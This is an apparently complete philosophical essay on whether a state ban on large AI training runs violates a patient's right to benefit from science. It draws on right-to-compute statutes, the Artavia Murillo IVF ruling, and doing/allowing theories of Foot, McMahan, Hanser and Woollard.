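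The political argument is that citizens need scientific knowledge to form political preferences that reflect their interests and values, so a government that controls the institutions producing this knowledge can undermine the democratic process that makes the government legitimate. Condorcet recommended in 1792 that no public power should have the authority to stop the development of truths that conflict with its policies. Wilholt reads the argument as a case for protecting researchers from governments and similarly powerful actors that want to steer science towards some results or suppress others.

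A ban on every training run above a certain size does not suppress any particular result. The political argument would be a much stronger objection to the ban if the government exempted its own laboratories or stopped independent researchers from checking what officials say about the danger. Companies can be a threat too. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that research groups without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced systems. Those groups formally have academic freedom but still cannot investigate. The negative reading offers them no remedy, because they lack computing power and nobody is interfering with them.

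Brown and Guston reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Science, Democracy, and the Right to Research* (2009). They favour a "republican" view, on which rights are claims to membership in a political community, over a "liberal" view, on which rights protect people against interference by society and the state. The republican view gives every citizen a general right to free inquiry, but this right does not necessarily cover all scientific research, and a claim to do particular research should depend on what that research contributes to democracy. Summarising his own position in *Cosa significa avere un diritto alla ricerca?*, Brown adds that a right to research may protect scientists from public interference without showing that any given project is worth pursuing.

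If the strength of the right depends on a contribution to democracy, it may not protect research that the majority dislikes, which arguably needs protection most. The general right to inquiry partly addresses this worry because it protects unpopular questions and theories, but it does not guarantee that a researcher may use a particular machine to investigate them.

These arguments support a freedom to inquire better than a freedom to run hazardous experiments or sell the results. People who hear a new theory can examine and reject it, but a dangerous experiment can injure them whatever they think of it. Selling a product usually exposes many more people to risk. It also has less to do with the search for knowledge, since researchers have already learned much of what they wanted to know from building a model by the time a company sells it.

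These lines are not always clear, particularly in AI. Some ideas are dangerous in themselves, such as instructions for making a pathogen, and training a model may be the only way to learn what it can do. But a training run that might get out of control is not only an inquiry. Weinstein, in *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science* (2009), suggests that American courts should ask whether a restriction on science truly affects fundamental individual rights or mainly concerns general welfare, which elected governments should decide. By that test, judges would rule on a law against discussing how large models work, while a one-year ban on training them looks more like a matter for legislators.

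### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators have tried to avoid these distinctions by protecting the computers themselves. Their "right to compute" laws are the purest form of the negative reading now in law, although they are based on property and expression and do not mention a right to benefit from science.

Without such laws, American AI companies have less protection than they might expect. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI restrictions may raise free speech issues under the First Amendment, but that there is no fundamental right to innovate. American courts stopped treating freedom of contract as fundamental in the 1930s. They now uphold most economic regulation if they can conceive of a legitimate reason for it, even if the legislature had a different one.

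Montana reversed this presumption for computing in April 2025. Section 2-10-204 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Right to compute* (2025), allows the government to restrict privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes only if the restrictions are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines computational resources to include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. Its examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and abating nuisances caused by data centres.

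Montana's right to compute gives people a freedom, but it does not come with funding or oblige anyone to give them a computer. California provided both a right and funding for stem cell research. In 2004, its voters approved Proposition 71, which created a state constitutional right to do the research. Keane notes in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research* that the state also earmarked $3 billion for it over ten years.

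If a Montana agency imposed the training ban, preventing a catastrophe would very probably count as a compelling interest, because the Act's list of examples is open-ended. The agency would have more trouble showing that the ban was "demonstrably necessary", because it is hard to demonstrate anything about an accident that has never happened. In *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, Morabito (2026) testified for the American Legislative Exchange Council, which has written a model version of the law, and praised the approach for moving the burden of proof from the citizen to the government and making agencies focus on "tangible, proven threats". If courts read the test that way, they would strike down almost any precaution against a first catastrophe, though the text of the Montana statute doesn't go that far.

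In other respects the Montana right is weaker than it sounds. It does not limit federal law, so Congress could impose the same ban on Montanans. It is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature could repeal or override. And because it protects only computing for "lawful purposes", a government could argue that training a model is no longer lawful once banned. The Act would protect nothing unless courts rejected this argument.

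A constitutional amendment would have fewer of these weaknesses, and some New Hampshire legislators proposed one. Their measure, CACR 6, would have barred anyone from infringing individuals' right to use computation resources. Lee and Castro, in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, support such measures and note that this one specified no exceptions. In Hohfeld's terms, it could have given residents an immunity against the legislature. The House rejected the amendment by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute* (2026), so it never reached the voters.

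New Hampshire's HB 1124, an ordinary bill similar to Montana's Act, got further. It based the right on privacy as well as on property and expression, according to the text reproduced in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026). FastDemocracy's page *relative to the right to compute* (2026) reports that a House committee backed the bill 15 to 0 and that the House passed it in March 2026. The bill then stalled in the Senate. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists its final status as "interim study" and confirms that it did not become law.

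In 2026, Barkley and Chinault's *Right to compute explained* listed only Montana as having enacted a right to compute. HB 1124 was still pending then, and Ohio and South Carolina also had bills before their legislatures. An Idaho bill to recognise computation as a form of personal expression had gone no further than a Senate committee when Lee and Castro wrote about it.

Critics object that these laws mainly protect large firms, and Montana's experience gives them some support. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) reports complaints from local officials that the Act is crippling the public's power to regulate unpopular development. The Act expressly allows governments to deal with nuisances from data centres, but a county that wants to impose some other condition may have to prove that it has a compelling reason.

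Barkley and Chinault reply that the right also covers laptops, phones and home servers, and they imagine a family whose home AI system is too powerful to run without official approval. That would be a serious intrusion. But their main real example is California's SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated AI systems by scale and computing power, and they concede that its thresholds were meant to cover only the largest developers. They fear that later laws would lower the thresholds.

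The objection shows how little a purely negative right gives to someone without resources. A university group that cannot afford to train a large model gains almost nothing from a law that forbids the state to stop it. The patient gains even less, because the Act protects people who own or use computers, and she wants to do neither. But the objection does not show that the right is a sham. Property rights are also worth most to people who own a lot, and small owners still need them.

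### Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica

The closest precedent for the patient is *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that a ban on a medical treatment interfered with the rights of people who wanted it. The claim was theirs rather than that of scientists or companies.

In 1995 Costa Rica issued a decree authorising in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for married couples. A private clinic treated 121 couples, and 15 babies were born. In March 2000 the Constitutional Chamber of the country's Supreme Court annulled the decree. It held that an embryo is a person from conception and that IVF, as doctors then practised it, exposed embryos to a disproportionate risk of death.

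Grettel Artavia Murillo and Miguel Mejías Carballo had been through eight artificial inseminations and mortgaged their home to pay for them. In February 2000 their doctor told them that IVF was their last option. The ban came a month later, and they could not afford treatment abroad. Another couple, Ileana Henchoz and Miguel Yamuni, went to Spain for IVF.

Costa Rica argued that it had not prohibited IVF, since it could still permit a technique that did not endanger embryos. The Court gave more weight to the ruling's practical effect. Twelve years after the ruling, nobody was practising IVF in Costa Rica, and no existing form of IVF could meet the condition. The Court found that the ruling had interfered with the couples' private and family life, and then considered whether the interference was justified. It rejected the premise that an embryo is a person under the American Convention on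 Human Rights, as CEJIL's summary *Artavia Murillo y otros* explains, and held that Costa Rica had violated the Convention.

The Court relied mainly on the rights to private life, reproductive autonomy and founding a family, and only secondarily on the right to benefit from science. It held that the former rights extend to benefiting from scientific progress, and concluded that states may not impose "disproportionate and unnecessary restrictions" on reproductive decisions, whether in law or in practice. The Court may have taken this indirect approach partly because of limits on its jurisdiction. The right to science appears in the Protocol of San Salvador, a regional treaty, and Boggio and Romano note that the Court's jurisdiction over that treaty covers only education and trade unions.

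The judgment helps the patient in two ways. First, the Court found that the ruling of 2000 interfered with the couples' rights, even though the ruling was about what clinics could do. This is authority for saying that a state can interfere with one person's rights by forbidding someone else to help her, although philosophers disagree about whether blocking aid in this way is always an interference. Second, the Court did not ask the couples to prove that IVF would have worked. It said nobody could know whether they would have had children, so the interference lay only in the loss of an autonomous decision about which treatments to try. The patient can similarly argue that she need not prove that AI would have cured her.

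Yet the patient has no treatment to choose. The couples had chosen IVF, which Costa Rican doctors had performed for years and were willing to continue, and the ruling even interrupted treatment that some couples had begun. The patient wants a cure as much as the couples wanted children, and she may have equally willing helpers, but the ban doesn't force her to give up a treatment she has chosen.

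*Artavia Murillo* is much more useful to existing users of AI. If a state ordered clinics to stop using a diagnostic model while their patients were in the middle of treatment, those patients could rely on the judgment almost directly. In an intermediate case, an AI system has already designed a promising drug, but a restriction stops the company from running the model it needs to complete the trials. A patient could then name the drug and the doctors waiting to test it, even if nobody could prescribe it to her yet. The analogy is stronger the closer a cure is to something a doctor could offer her, so it is weak for most of the cures that people hope to get from future models.

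Even the user might lose. Costa Rica's defence failed largely because the Court rejected its view of embryos, whereas a state that restricts AI to prevent a catastrophe is trying to protect people whose right to life nobody disputes.

### Can the patient borrow the researcher's claim?

The patient might instead rely on the researcher's freedom. On the epistemological argument, research should be free because of the knowledge it produces, and the patient is one of the people who would use that knowledge. She could therefore say that the state wrongs her when it stops the researcher.

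This does not follow, because a right can exist for the sake of people who do not hold it. For example, governments may not dismiss judges at will, mainly so that litigants get a fair hearing. If a government unlawfully dismisses a judge, however, the judge has the claim to reinstatement. People who might have appeared before her have also lost something, but it would be odd to say that each of them has a right to her reinstatement.

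The law can give beneficiaries a claim of their own. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it, so a reader can complain when a state silences a willing writer. Article 15(3) of the Covenant has no comparable provision for people who would benefit from research. Article 15(1)(b) protects them, but leaves open whether they have a claim against a halt to research.

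Suppose the state paid the researchers and developers enough that they all gladly agreed to the ban. They would then have no complaint. If the patient's claim derived only from theirs, she would have no complaint either, even though her cure would come just as late. If she still has a complaint, it must rest on a claim of her own against the state, and the researchers' liberty does not give her one.

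## What is the case for saying that AI restrictions only fail to provide a good?

On the positive reading, the patient may well have her own claim against the state, but it is a claim to receive help. The ban would then wrong her only if it left her with less help than the state owed her.

### Benefits that do not yet exist

The case for this reading starts from the fact that nobody has invented the cures yet.

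1. Nobody has the cures that the patient wants, because they do not exist.
2. The state cannot take from her something that she does not have.
3. The cures will exist only if other people work to create them. Engineers have to train models, chemists have to test compounds, and volunteers have to take part in trials.
4. A claim to have the cures created is therefore a claim to other people's work, which makes it a positive claim.
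5. So the ban takes nothing from her, and at most it leaves a positive claim unmet.

Suppose the state had banned nothing, but the country's AI engineers had all lost interest in their work and quit. The patient would be as badly off as she is under the ban, but it would be absurd to say that the engineers had violated her rights. This suggests that she has no claim against them to the cures themselves. She may still have a claim that the state not prevent willing engineers from working, but that separate claim needs its own defence.

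What the state could owe her is also limited because the cures do not exist. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, use Henry Shue's idea that people with a human right can demand that society guarantee their enjoyment of some good against standard threats. A state can guarantee clean water because people know how to supply it, but it can't guarantee a cure that nobody has discovered. It can owe the patient at most a reasonable effort to find one. Progressive realisation requires roughly that, and the ban need not prevent it.

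The patient also competes for resources with people who need existing medicines. Yu (2025), in *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science*, describes this conflict during the COVID-19 pandemic, when scarce resources had to be split between giving existing vaccines to as many people as possible and preparing for new variants. The Committee asks states both to advance science and to spread its applications, but Yu finds the Committee largely neutral about which should come first, so each side could invoke the right to science. On the positive reading, a government that pauses the training of new models while paying for rural clinics to use existing ones has arguably chosen between two legitimate ways of fulfilling the right.

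Future benefits still matter. The philosopher Pogge explains in *The Health Impact Fund and Human Rights* (2009) that the main argument for strict drug patents in poorer countries is that they may encourage companies to develop medicines that would otherwise come much later, if at all. Governments that accept this argument let high prices keep existing medicines from living patients so that new ones may be invented. It would be inconsistent for them to dismiss future medicines when deciding whether to ban AI models. But a future benefit can be a good reason for a policy even if nobody has a right to it.

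### A claim to benefit from technology

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), who work at the AI company Google DeepMind, defend a much larger positive claim than the one the patient needs. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies, which requires more than having an opportunity to benefit or not being "actively impeded" from doing so. For example, a villager may be legally free to use AI but, like two billion other people, have no internet connection. In their view, she has an unmet claim even though nobody is interfering with her.

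They are mostly concerned with how people share technology, not how fast they invent it. They begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. By contrast, after a Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let its competitors use it without paying royalties. Both inventions existed, and the question was who could use them. The patient's complaint is different because nobody is hiding an existing cure from her.

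Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments, and the one based on human rights is closest to her case. It starts from a short list of rights to the goods that people need for a minimally decent life, such as food, health, shelter and education. Other people have positive duties to help those who lack these goods. When a technology is the only way to supply them, as when only a drug can prevent many deaths in an epidemic, people have a claim to it that can override its owner's right to exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think a claim may also exist when technology is the best feasible way to meet the need, perhaps because other forms of aid would take decades.

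One of the three difficulties they raise for this argument is that it may support claims only to particular technologies in particular emergencies. They concede that AI is not yet important or pervasive enough for most of its uses to qualify. They reply that the argument becomes more general if the technology need only be important for a right, not strictly necessary. Electricity, for instance, helps to secure almost every basic good, and advanced AI may come to do the same. The patient can use this reply, but she still has to show that her cure depends on the banned models.

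Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that the duty to meet these claims can extend beyond states to the companies that control the technology.

The remaining difficulty is that the argument weakens as people's basic needs are met, and eventually gives them no further claim. This excludes many of the benefits people expect from AI. If a comfortable office worker has to wait a year for better software, for example, the wait does not violate her human rights on this argument. A critic of the ban therefore cannot count all the economic growth it prevents as a rights violation, but only the growth that would have reached people whose basic needs are unmet, such as the one person in ten who lives on less than $3 a day.

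This limit is harder to place for the patient. Her need is serious, but if the right to health covered every disease somebody might one day cure, it would have no limit, since most people eventually fall ill with something doctors cannot treat. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that what people can claim depends partly on the technology of their time. Someone with pneumonia can claim antibiotics today but could not have claimed them in 1900. By the same reasoning, a future patient might have a right to the cures AI makes ordinary, while today's patient has a right only to good care by today's standards. Better technology can enlarge the right once it exists, but this does not give anyone a right to have it sooner.

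Their other four arguments go beyond basic needs, but they are of little help to the patient because they are better arguments against hoarding AI than against delaying it. Under the argument from beneficence, people ought to do something extraordinarily good when they can do it with little sacrifice. This covers any benefit AI might bring, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh present it as part of morality beyond human rights. Another argument is that developers owe something in return for relying on knowledge that humanity has built up over centuries, but a company that is banned from building a model has no gains from that model to share. The other two, from the unfairness of where people are born and from unjust global institutions, are also mainly about distribution.

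*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 27 of the Universal Declaration but argues for a right to govern AI, under which communities would help set its constraints and decide which risks are acceptable. It describes people who only use AI services, without any say over them, as having a minimal right to AI. A community could exercise the fuller right by choosing the ban, so the paper gives the patient less help than its title suggests.

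### Worse off than when?

Whether the ban harms the patient depends on the baseline, the situation we compare with her present one. The argument from benefits that do not yet exist rests on the premise that she cannot lose what she never had. But people often say that someone has lost out because she is worse off than she would have been.

The same problem arises in a philosophical debate about poverty. Pogge argues that rich countries harm the world's poor, rather than merely failing to help them, by imposing unjust international rules. Patten, in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, replies that whether this counts as harm depends on the baseline for comparison. The baseline could be how things were at some earlier time, or how they would have been without the rules. Daskal (2013), in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*,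 explains that Pogge finds both baselines inadequate and instead compares the poor's situation with what justice requires.

Suppose that when the ban begins, 300 of every 1,000 patients with the disease survive. Five years later, ordinary research has raised that number to 350. Without the ban, it would have been 500. Suppose also that a just state would have made enough effort to save 400.

| Baseline | Survivors per 1,000 at the baseline | Survivors per 1,000 with the ban | Difference |
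|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 300 | 350 | 50 more |
| Without the ban | 500 | 350 | 150 fewer |
| What the state owed | 400 | 350 | 50 fewer |

The same facts look different depending on the baseline. Patients are better off than they were before the ban, so the state seems only to have failed to give them more. But compared with how patients would have fared without the ban, the state seems to have caused 150 deaths per 1,000.

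Hospitals can measure how patients fared before the ban, so using that as the baseline means nobody has to guess what an untrained model would have discovered. This baseline also avoids the conclusion that a government harms patients whenever it passes a tax or planning rule that happens to slow research.

But people can be better off than before and still be harmed. Daskal reports Pogge's example of the Jim Crow laws, which harmed African Americans even though life under them was far better than slavery. In the numerical example, too, the extra 50 people survived because of ordinary research, not the ban. A state that banned all work on polio vaccines in 1950 would have left every child with the protection she already had, but it would be hard to deny that the ban harmed a child paralysed by polio ten years later.

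The patient could also accept this baseline and argue that before the ban she had a good prospect of a cure, which the ban reduced. But other people often reduce our prospects without wronging us. If a rival applies for the job you want, your chances fall, but you had no claim to keep them as they were. The patient would have to show that she had a claim to her prospect, which is the point in dispute.

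Comparing how people fare under the ban with how they would fare without it is closer to the ordinary idea of harm, because it isolates the difference the ban makes. If a nurse secretly gives a recovering patient something that slows his recovery, he may get healthier every day and still be worse off than if she had not given it to him.

The obvious worry is that nobody can observe the 500 survivors. Pogge has a similar worry about judging what the world would be like if its history had been very different. A one-year ban is a much smaller change, but discoveries are notoriously difficult to predict, even over a few years.

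It is also unclear what "without the ban" means. Patten asks what we should imagine in place of the World Trade Organization when we ask whether it has caused poverty, and the same question arises here. If the alternative to the ban were no regulation, under which 500 of every 1,000 patients survived, the ban would lead to 150 more deaths. If the alternative were a licensing scheme under which 450 survived, it would lead to 100 more. The comparison also has to include the danger that led to the ban. Suppose the ban removed a risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. The ban would still reduce the patients' chance of survival if that risk was below 30%, since 70% of 500 is 350, the number who survive under the ban.

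Even if everyone agreed on the figures, they would show only that patients were worse off than they would otherwise have been, which is not enough to establish interference. If the state had merely cancelled a grant for the research, and survival had again reached only 350 instead of 500, patients would have lost just as much without any interference.

Harm can be measured against what the state owed. Pogge's own solution is to decide first what justice requires and then count a shortfall as harm. He calls the global order unjust if it foreseeably leads to human rights deficits that a feasible alternative would avoid without creating comparably serious problems. This baseline is attractive mainly because it avoids guesses about distant history and does not treat an unjust past as the standard.

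Patten objects that this baseline can count a failure to help as a harm, depending on how one defines justice. He imagines that 18 million people die of poverty each year under existing rules and that 2 million would die under fair ones. If justice requires only fair rules, the existing rules cause 16 million deaths. If justice requires that nobody fall avoidably below a minimum, the rich also harm the other 2 million by not giving aid that could have saved them, so the definition of harm now includes a positive duty to give aid.

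The patient would face the same objection. If the state owes patients enough effort to save 400 in every 1,000, the ban leaves them 50 survivors short. If it owes only enough to save 320, 30 more survive than its duty required. We must therefore know what the state owes her before we can say whether it has harmed her. And if it owes her help, calling the shortfall "harm" doesn't make it interference.

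The positive reading is easiest to defend by comparing the patient's situation with the one before the ban, but the polio example makes that defense hard to accept. Its defenders would do better to admit that the ban may leave her worse off than she would have been without it, but deny that this makes the ban an interference with her rights.

### Forbidding others to supply the good

Even if the state had no duty to supply the cures, it may have done wrong by forbidding other people to supply them. This objection is more serious than the worries about baselines because it is consistent with most of the positive reading. The patient asks the state only to let willing people do the research, not to pay for it or force anyone to do it.

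Patents show how plausible the objection is. Pogge (2023), in *Pharmaceutical Patents and Economic Inequality*, describes sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug that Gilead introduced in 2013. In the United States it cost $84,000 per course, roughly 3,000 times the variable cost of production. Five years later, only about 7% of the 71 million people with the disease had received treatment. Other manufacturers were willing and able to sell cheap copies, but the law in many countries forbade it. Pogge concludes that governments arguably violate patients' human rights when they adopt and enforce such laws. Someone could accept this conclusion without thinking that governments must make the drug themselves.

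A defender of the positive reading might point out that sofosbuvir existed, whereas the patient's cures do not. This makes her loss much less certain, but it does not remove the objection, because the cheap pills did not exist either. The knowledge of how to make them existed, but the law stopped manufacturers from using it. If a state could not interfere with people by preventing the production of things that do not yet exist, patent laws could not interfere with patients who needed those pills, which is implausible.

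The positive reading therefore needs another premise, perhaps that a person's claim that the state not block a supplier can be no stronger than her claim to what the supplier provides. On that premise, if the patient has at most a weak claim to undiscovered cures, she has at most a weak complaint about the ban.

Defenders of the positive reading can support this premise with an argument from Daskal's work on poverty. He compares four duties: not to kill, to rescue, not to participate in institutions that kill, and not to participate in institutions that fail to rescue. Daskal argues that the last duty, though worded as a negative one, matters only because rescue matters, so it is roughly as strong as the positive duty to rescue. Defenders can say the same about a duty not to ban research. A state could comply by doing nothing, but if the only reason for the duty is that patients need cures,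 it should be no stronger than the duty to help them get cures.

The analogy is not close enough to settle the matter, because an institution can fail to rescue people without stopping anyone else from rescuing them, while the ban does stop people. The premise also implies that if a state owed a hungry man no food, it could forbid a charity to feed him and he would have no complaint, which very few people would accept.

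A weaker premise might avoid this result. Perhaps a state must always have a good reason to stop people from helping one another, and the rule against the charity is wrong because the state has no such reason. A state that fears a catastrophe does have a reason to ban dangerous models. On this view, the requirement is a general rule of decent government, and a state could break it without interfering with anyone's right to benefit from science.

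The patient and the hungry man can both answer that a duty not to stop willing helpers without good reason is a negative duty, and that the state owes it to them because they are the ones who go without help. Whether they are right depends on whether stopping a helper counts as interfering with the person in need.

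## Is blocking someone who would have helped an interference or a failure to help?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the technology investor Marc Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls a death "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it but somebody stopped that AI from existing. His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

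Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anybody was seriously calling to slow AI in science and medicine, and by pointing out that AI could kill people. Neither reply refutes him. The training ban would slow medical research even though the state is not targeting medicine. The danger that AI could kill people may justify the ban, but the ban could still cause deaths.

Taken literally, the claim is still false, because murder normally involves an intention to kill or something close to it, and a government that fears a catastrophe does not want any patient to die. But people can kill without intending to, as when a driver swerves to avoid a crowd and hits a pedestrian. So the weaker claim that the ban kills the patients the models would have saved deserves a test. The argument for it would be as follows.

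1. Without the ban, developers would have built models that led to cures for certain patients.
2. By stopping the developers, the state prevented those patients from being saved.
3. Anyone who prevents a person from being saved kills that person.
4. Therefore the state kills those patients.

Nobody can be sure of the first premise, but even if it is true, the third is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a case in which you have given your accountant full control of your money. You learn that, because of a misunderstanding, he is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save lives in a remote village, so you phone and stop him. You have prevented the villagers from being saved, and perhaps you should be ashamed, but few people would say that you killed them. If the third premise were true, a venture capital firm that withdrew its offer to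 fund a medical AI company would be killing the company's future patients.

It would be just as wrong to say that preventing a rescue is never killing. In many guns, as the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier, but nobody concludes that the gunman merely allows his victim to die.

The accountant's client and the training ban both prevent help, but only the ban is a case of blocked aid, in which someone stops a third party from giving help they were willing to give. The client withheld her own money. The state stopped other people who might have helped the patient, so it did more than fail to help her, even though it did not cause her disease.

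Classifying such cases by how wrong they seem is risky. Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues suggest that people's moral views affect whether they describe someone as doing harm or allowing it. Someone who already thinks an AI ban is outrageous may therefore be more likely to call it killing, and a supporter more likely to call it a delay. Philosophers have tried to find a more reliable principle.

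### Foot on harmful sequences

Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate, asked how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in harm. Suppose a man is trapped on a hillside below a large boulder, an example adapted from Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. You could be involved in his death in four ways.

- You *initiate* the sequence if you push the boulder towards him.
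- You *sustain* it if the boulder is coming to a stop and you push it again.
- You *enable* it if you remove a log that would have stopped the boulder.
- You *forbear to prevent* it if you could free him and do not.

For Foot, initiating and sustaining are ways of doing harm, while enabling and forbearing to prevent are ways of allowing it.

In the patient's case, the harmful sequence is her disease, which the state did not start. By stopping people from building a barrier to it, the state came closest to enabling the harm, although it did not remove an existing barrier. So Foot would say that the state allowed the harm. This favours the positive reading, because Foot also held that violating a right against interference must involve doing harm. She thought of interference as breaking into one sequence and starting another. The ban does break into the developers' research, but that sequence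 is not what makes the patient ill.

The verdict is less secure than it looks. If the cure would have ended the disease, the ban keeps the disease going when it would otherwise have stopped. That is roughly how Foot defines sustaining, which counts as doing harm. Woollard complains that Foot never explains how to tell enabling from sustaining, and the verdict depends on that distinction. "Enabling" seems the more natural word because the ban does nothing to the disease itself, but a patient who rejected that word would not be making an obvious mistake.

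### McMahan on withdrawing aid

*Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (McMahan 1993) gives an example that is hard to fit into Foot's scheme. A man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter has put a self-standing net where it will catch him. In one version, the man's enemy takes the net away. In another, the firefighter moves it to catch two other people who are about to fall. Both remove a barrier, so on the usual interpretation of Foot both merely allow the man to die, but McMahan thinks the enemy kills him and the firefighter lets him die.

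On McMahan's account, someone who removes a barrier merely allows harm if and only if:

- she provided the barrier herself; and
- the barrier either needs more from her to keep working or is not yet in operation.

In all other cases, removing the barrier is doing harm. The firefighter falls under the exception because the net is his and has not caught anybody yet. The enemy does not, because he provided nothing.

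Developers would have trained the models, and researchers would have used them to look for cures. Because the state did not provide the help that the ban cuts off, the ban fails the first condition of McMahan's test and counts as doing harm. The cures are years from completion, but this does not change the result, because an act must meet both conditions to count as allowing harm. If the state had been paying for the research and had stopped, it would have been withdrawing its own unfinished help, and would only have allowed the harm.

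However, McMahan designed his test for barriers that already exist, like the firefighter's net, and the patient doesn't have one yet. The ban is more like an order that keeps the firefighter in the station. According to Woollard, the reasoning behind McMahan's test is that the enemy's victim was already safe without further aid from the enemy. The patient also needs no further aid from the state, but she is far from safe because she still needs years of successful work by other people. So the test counts against the ban more clearly than the reasoning behind the test does.

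McMahan also allows one person to act on another's behalf, so a second firefighter could equally have moved the net. If the AI companies had asked for the ban, perhaps because none of them dared to stop alone, the state could say that it was helping them withdraw their aid, but it cannot say this of companies that object.

Samuel Rickless thinks that removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm, and he attributes our reaction to the enemy to the enemy's malice. He would say that even a passer-by who moves the net from one person to save five merely allows the one to die. The state resembles this passer-by, since it blocks help to some people to protect others and has no ill will toward the patient.

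Woollard answers with two cases in which a man takes a net for the same reason, to save his wife from a nearby fire. In one, he takes back his own net from under someone who is falling. In the other, he takes a net that belongs to that person. Only the first seems permissible, so malice cannot be the whole explanation, and it seems to matter whose net it is. But the training ban matches neither case, because the computers and the expertise belong to the developers, not to the state or the patient.

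McMahan himself suggests, in the abstract of *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, that as the distinction between killing and letting die becomes clearer, the intuitions it supports may seem less well grounded than we would like.

### Hanser's third category

Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing someone from being saved is a different kind of act from both killing and letting die. Suppose a car is rolling towards a cliff and someone moves a rock that would have stopped it, so the driver dies. Hanser would say that she has prevented him from being saved, but has neither killed him nor let him die.

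Hanser thinks that preventing a rescue infringes a negative right, as killing does, but that, other things being equal, it is no worse than letting someone die. It is worse if the person who took away the resources the victim needed did not own them.

This account describes the training ban better than the others. Both readings of the right to benefit from science rest on the assumption that if the patient's claim is negative, it is also strong. Hanser denies that this follows. On his account, she could be right that the state has interfered with her and still have a complaint no weightier than one about being refused help. The ban is somewhat worse than a refusal to help, because the state doesn't own the computers it has ordered companies not to use.

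Hanser adds a condition that the patient may not meet. Someone prevents a person from being saved only if a rescue was actually about to happen. The rock was already lying in the car's path, but nobody can identify a cure that was about to reach the patient. The state might know that some people will die over the next twenty years because of the ban, even though the ban has not interrupted the rescue of anyone today. A patient in a drug trial that must close because of an AI restriction would easily meet the condition.

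Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland propose another third category, "enabling", for cases in which someone's action contributes to a harm but no complete causal process connects the two. They argue that people must give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. If the ban enables harm in this sense, the state needs a better reason for it than for cancelling a grant, but not as good a reason as for poisoning somebody. Barry and others have run studies which, they argue, show that ordinary people treat the removal of barriers as a distinct kind of conduct. That is some evidence that the category is natural, although ordinary people could be wrong about how much it matters.

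### Woollard on ownership

The net cases suggest that ownership matters, and Fiona Woollard's book *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) tries to explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that nothing, not even our bodies, would really belong to us without protection against two kinds of imposition. The first is other people harming what is ours. The second is a moral requirement to use what is ours for other people's benefit whenever they need it. We therefore need both a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it.

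Woollard holds that someone does harm if a complete chain of "substantial" facts leads from her behaviour to the harm. If she pushes a boulder and it hits someone, the push, the rolling of the boulder and the impact make up such a chain. The absence of a barrier is normally a background condition and not a link in the chain, but it counts as a link if the barrier belonged to the victim. So a man who takes away the net below a falling person does harm if the net belongs to that person, but merely allows harm if the net is his own.

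On Woollard's account, the state would do the patient harm if it confiscated medicine from her cupboard. The training ban takes nothing of hers, but the state cannot easily claim that it is merely allowing harm. People are permitted to allow harm so that they can keep control of their own bodies and belongings, whereas the state is controlling what the developers do with theirs. Woollard's account therefore clearly implies that the state has imposed on the developers. It has imposed on the patient only if the help they would have given her was already, in some sense, hers.

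An account based on what belongs to whom cannot tell us whether the patient had a claim to unobstructed help, which is the question we started with, because we need that answer before we can use the account to classify the ban. Measuring harm against what justice requires is circular in the same way. Woollard's account may also have gaps. A review of her book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), argues that it seems unable to account for some clear cases of doing harm.

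It may be better to ask directly whether people can have a claim against those who block help even when they have no claim to the help itself. If the state forbids a charity to feed a hungry man, he seems to have such a claim. You seem to have one too if your neighbour offers to drive you to hospital and a stranger locks him in his garage. You would still have a complaint even if your neighbour forgave the stranger.

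Someone can prevent help without interfering as the stranger does. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, a sceptical essay on these distinctions, jokes that if withdrawing aid counts as killing, people should be careful about commenting on grant applications that would otherwise have succeeded. Someone who persuades a foundation not to fund a clinic may leave its patients just as badly off as if she had burned it down. But the foundation still decided what to do with its own money. The stranger interferes because he overrides the neighbour in the garage, who wanted to help. A legal ban overrides developers in the same way, and I think this is the best argument for the negative reading.

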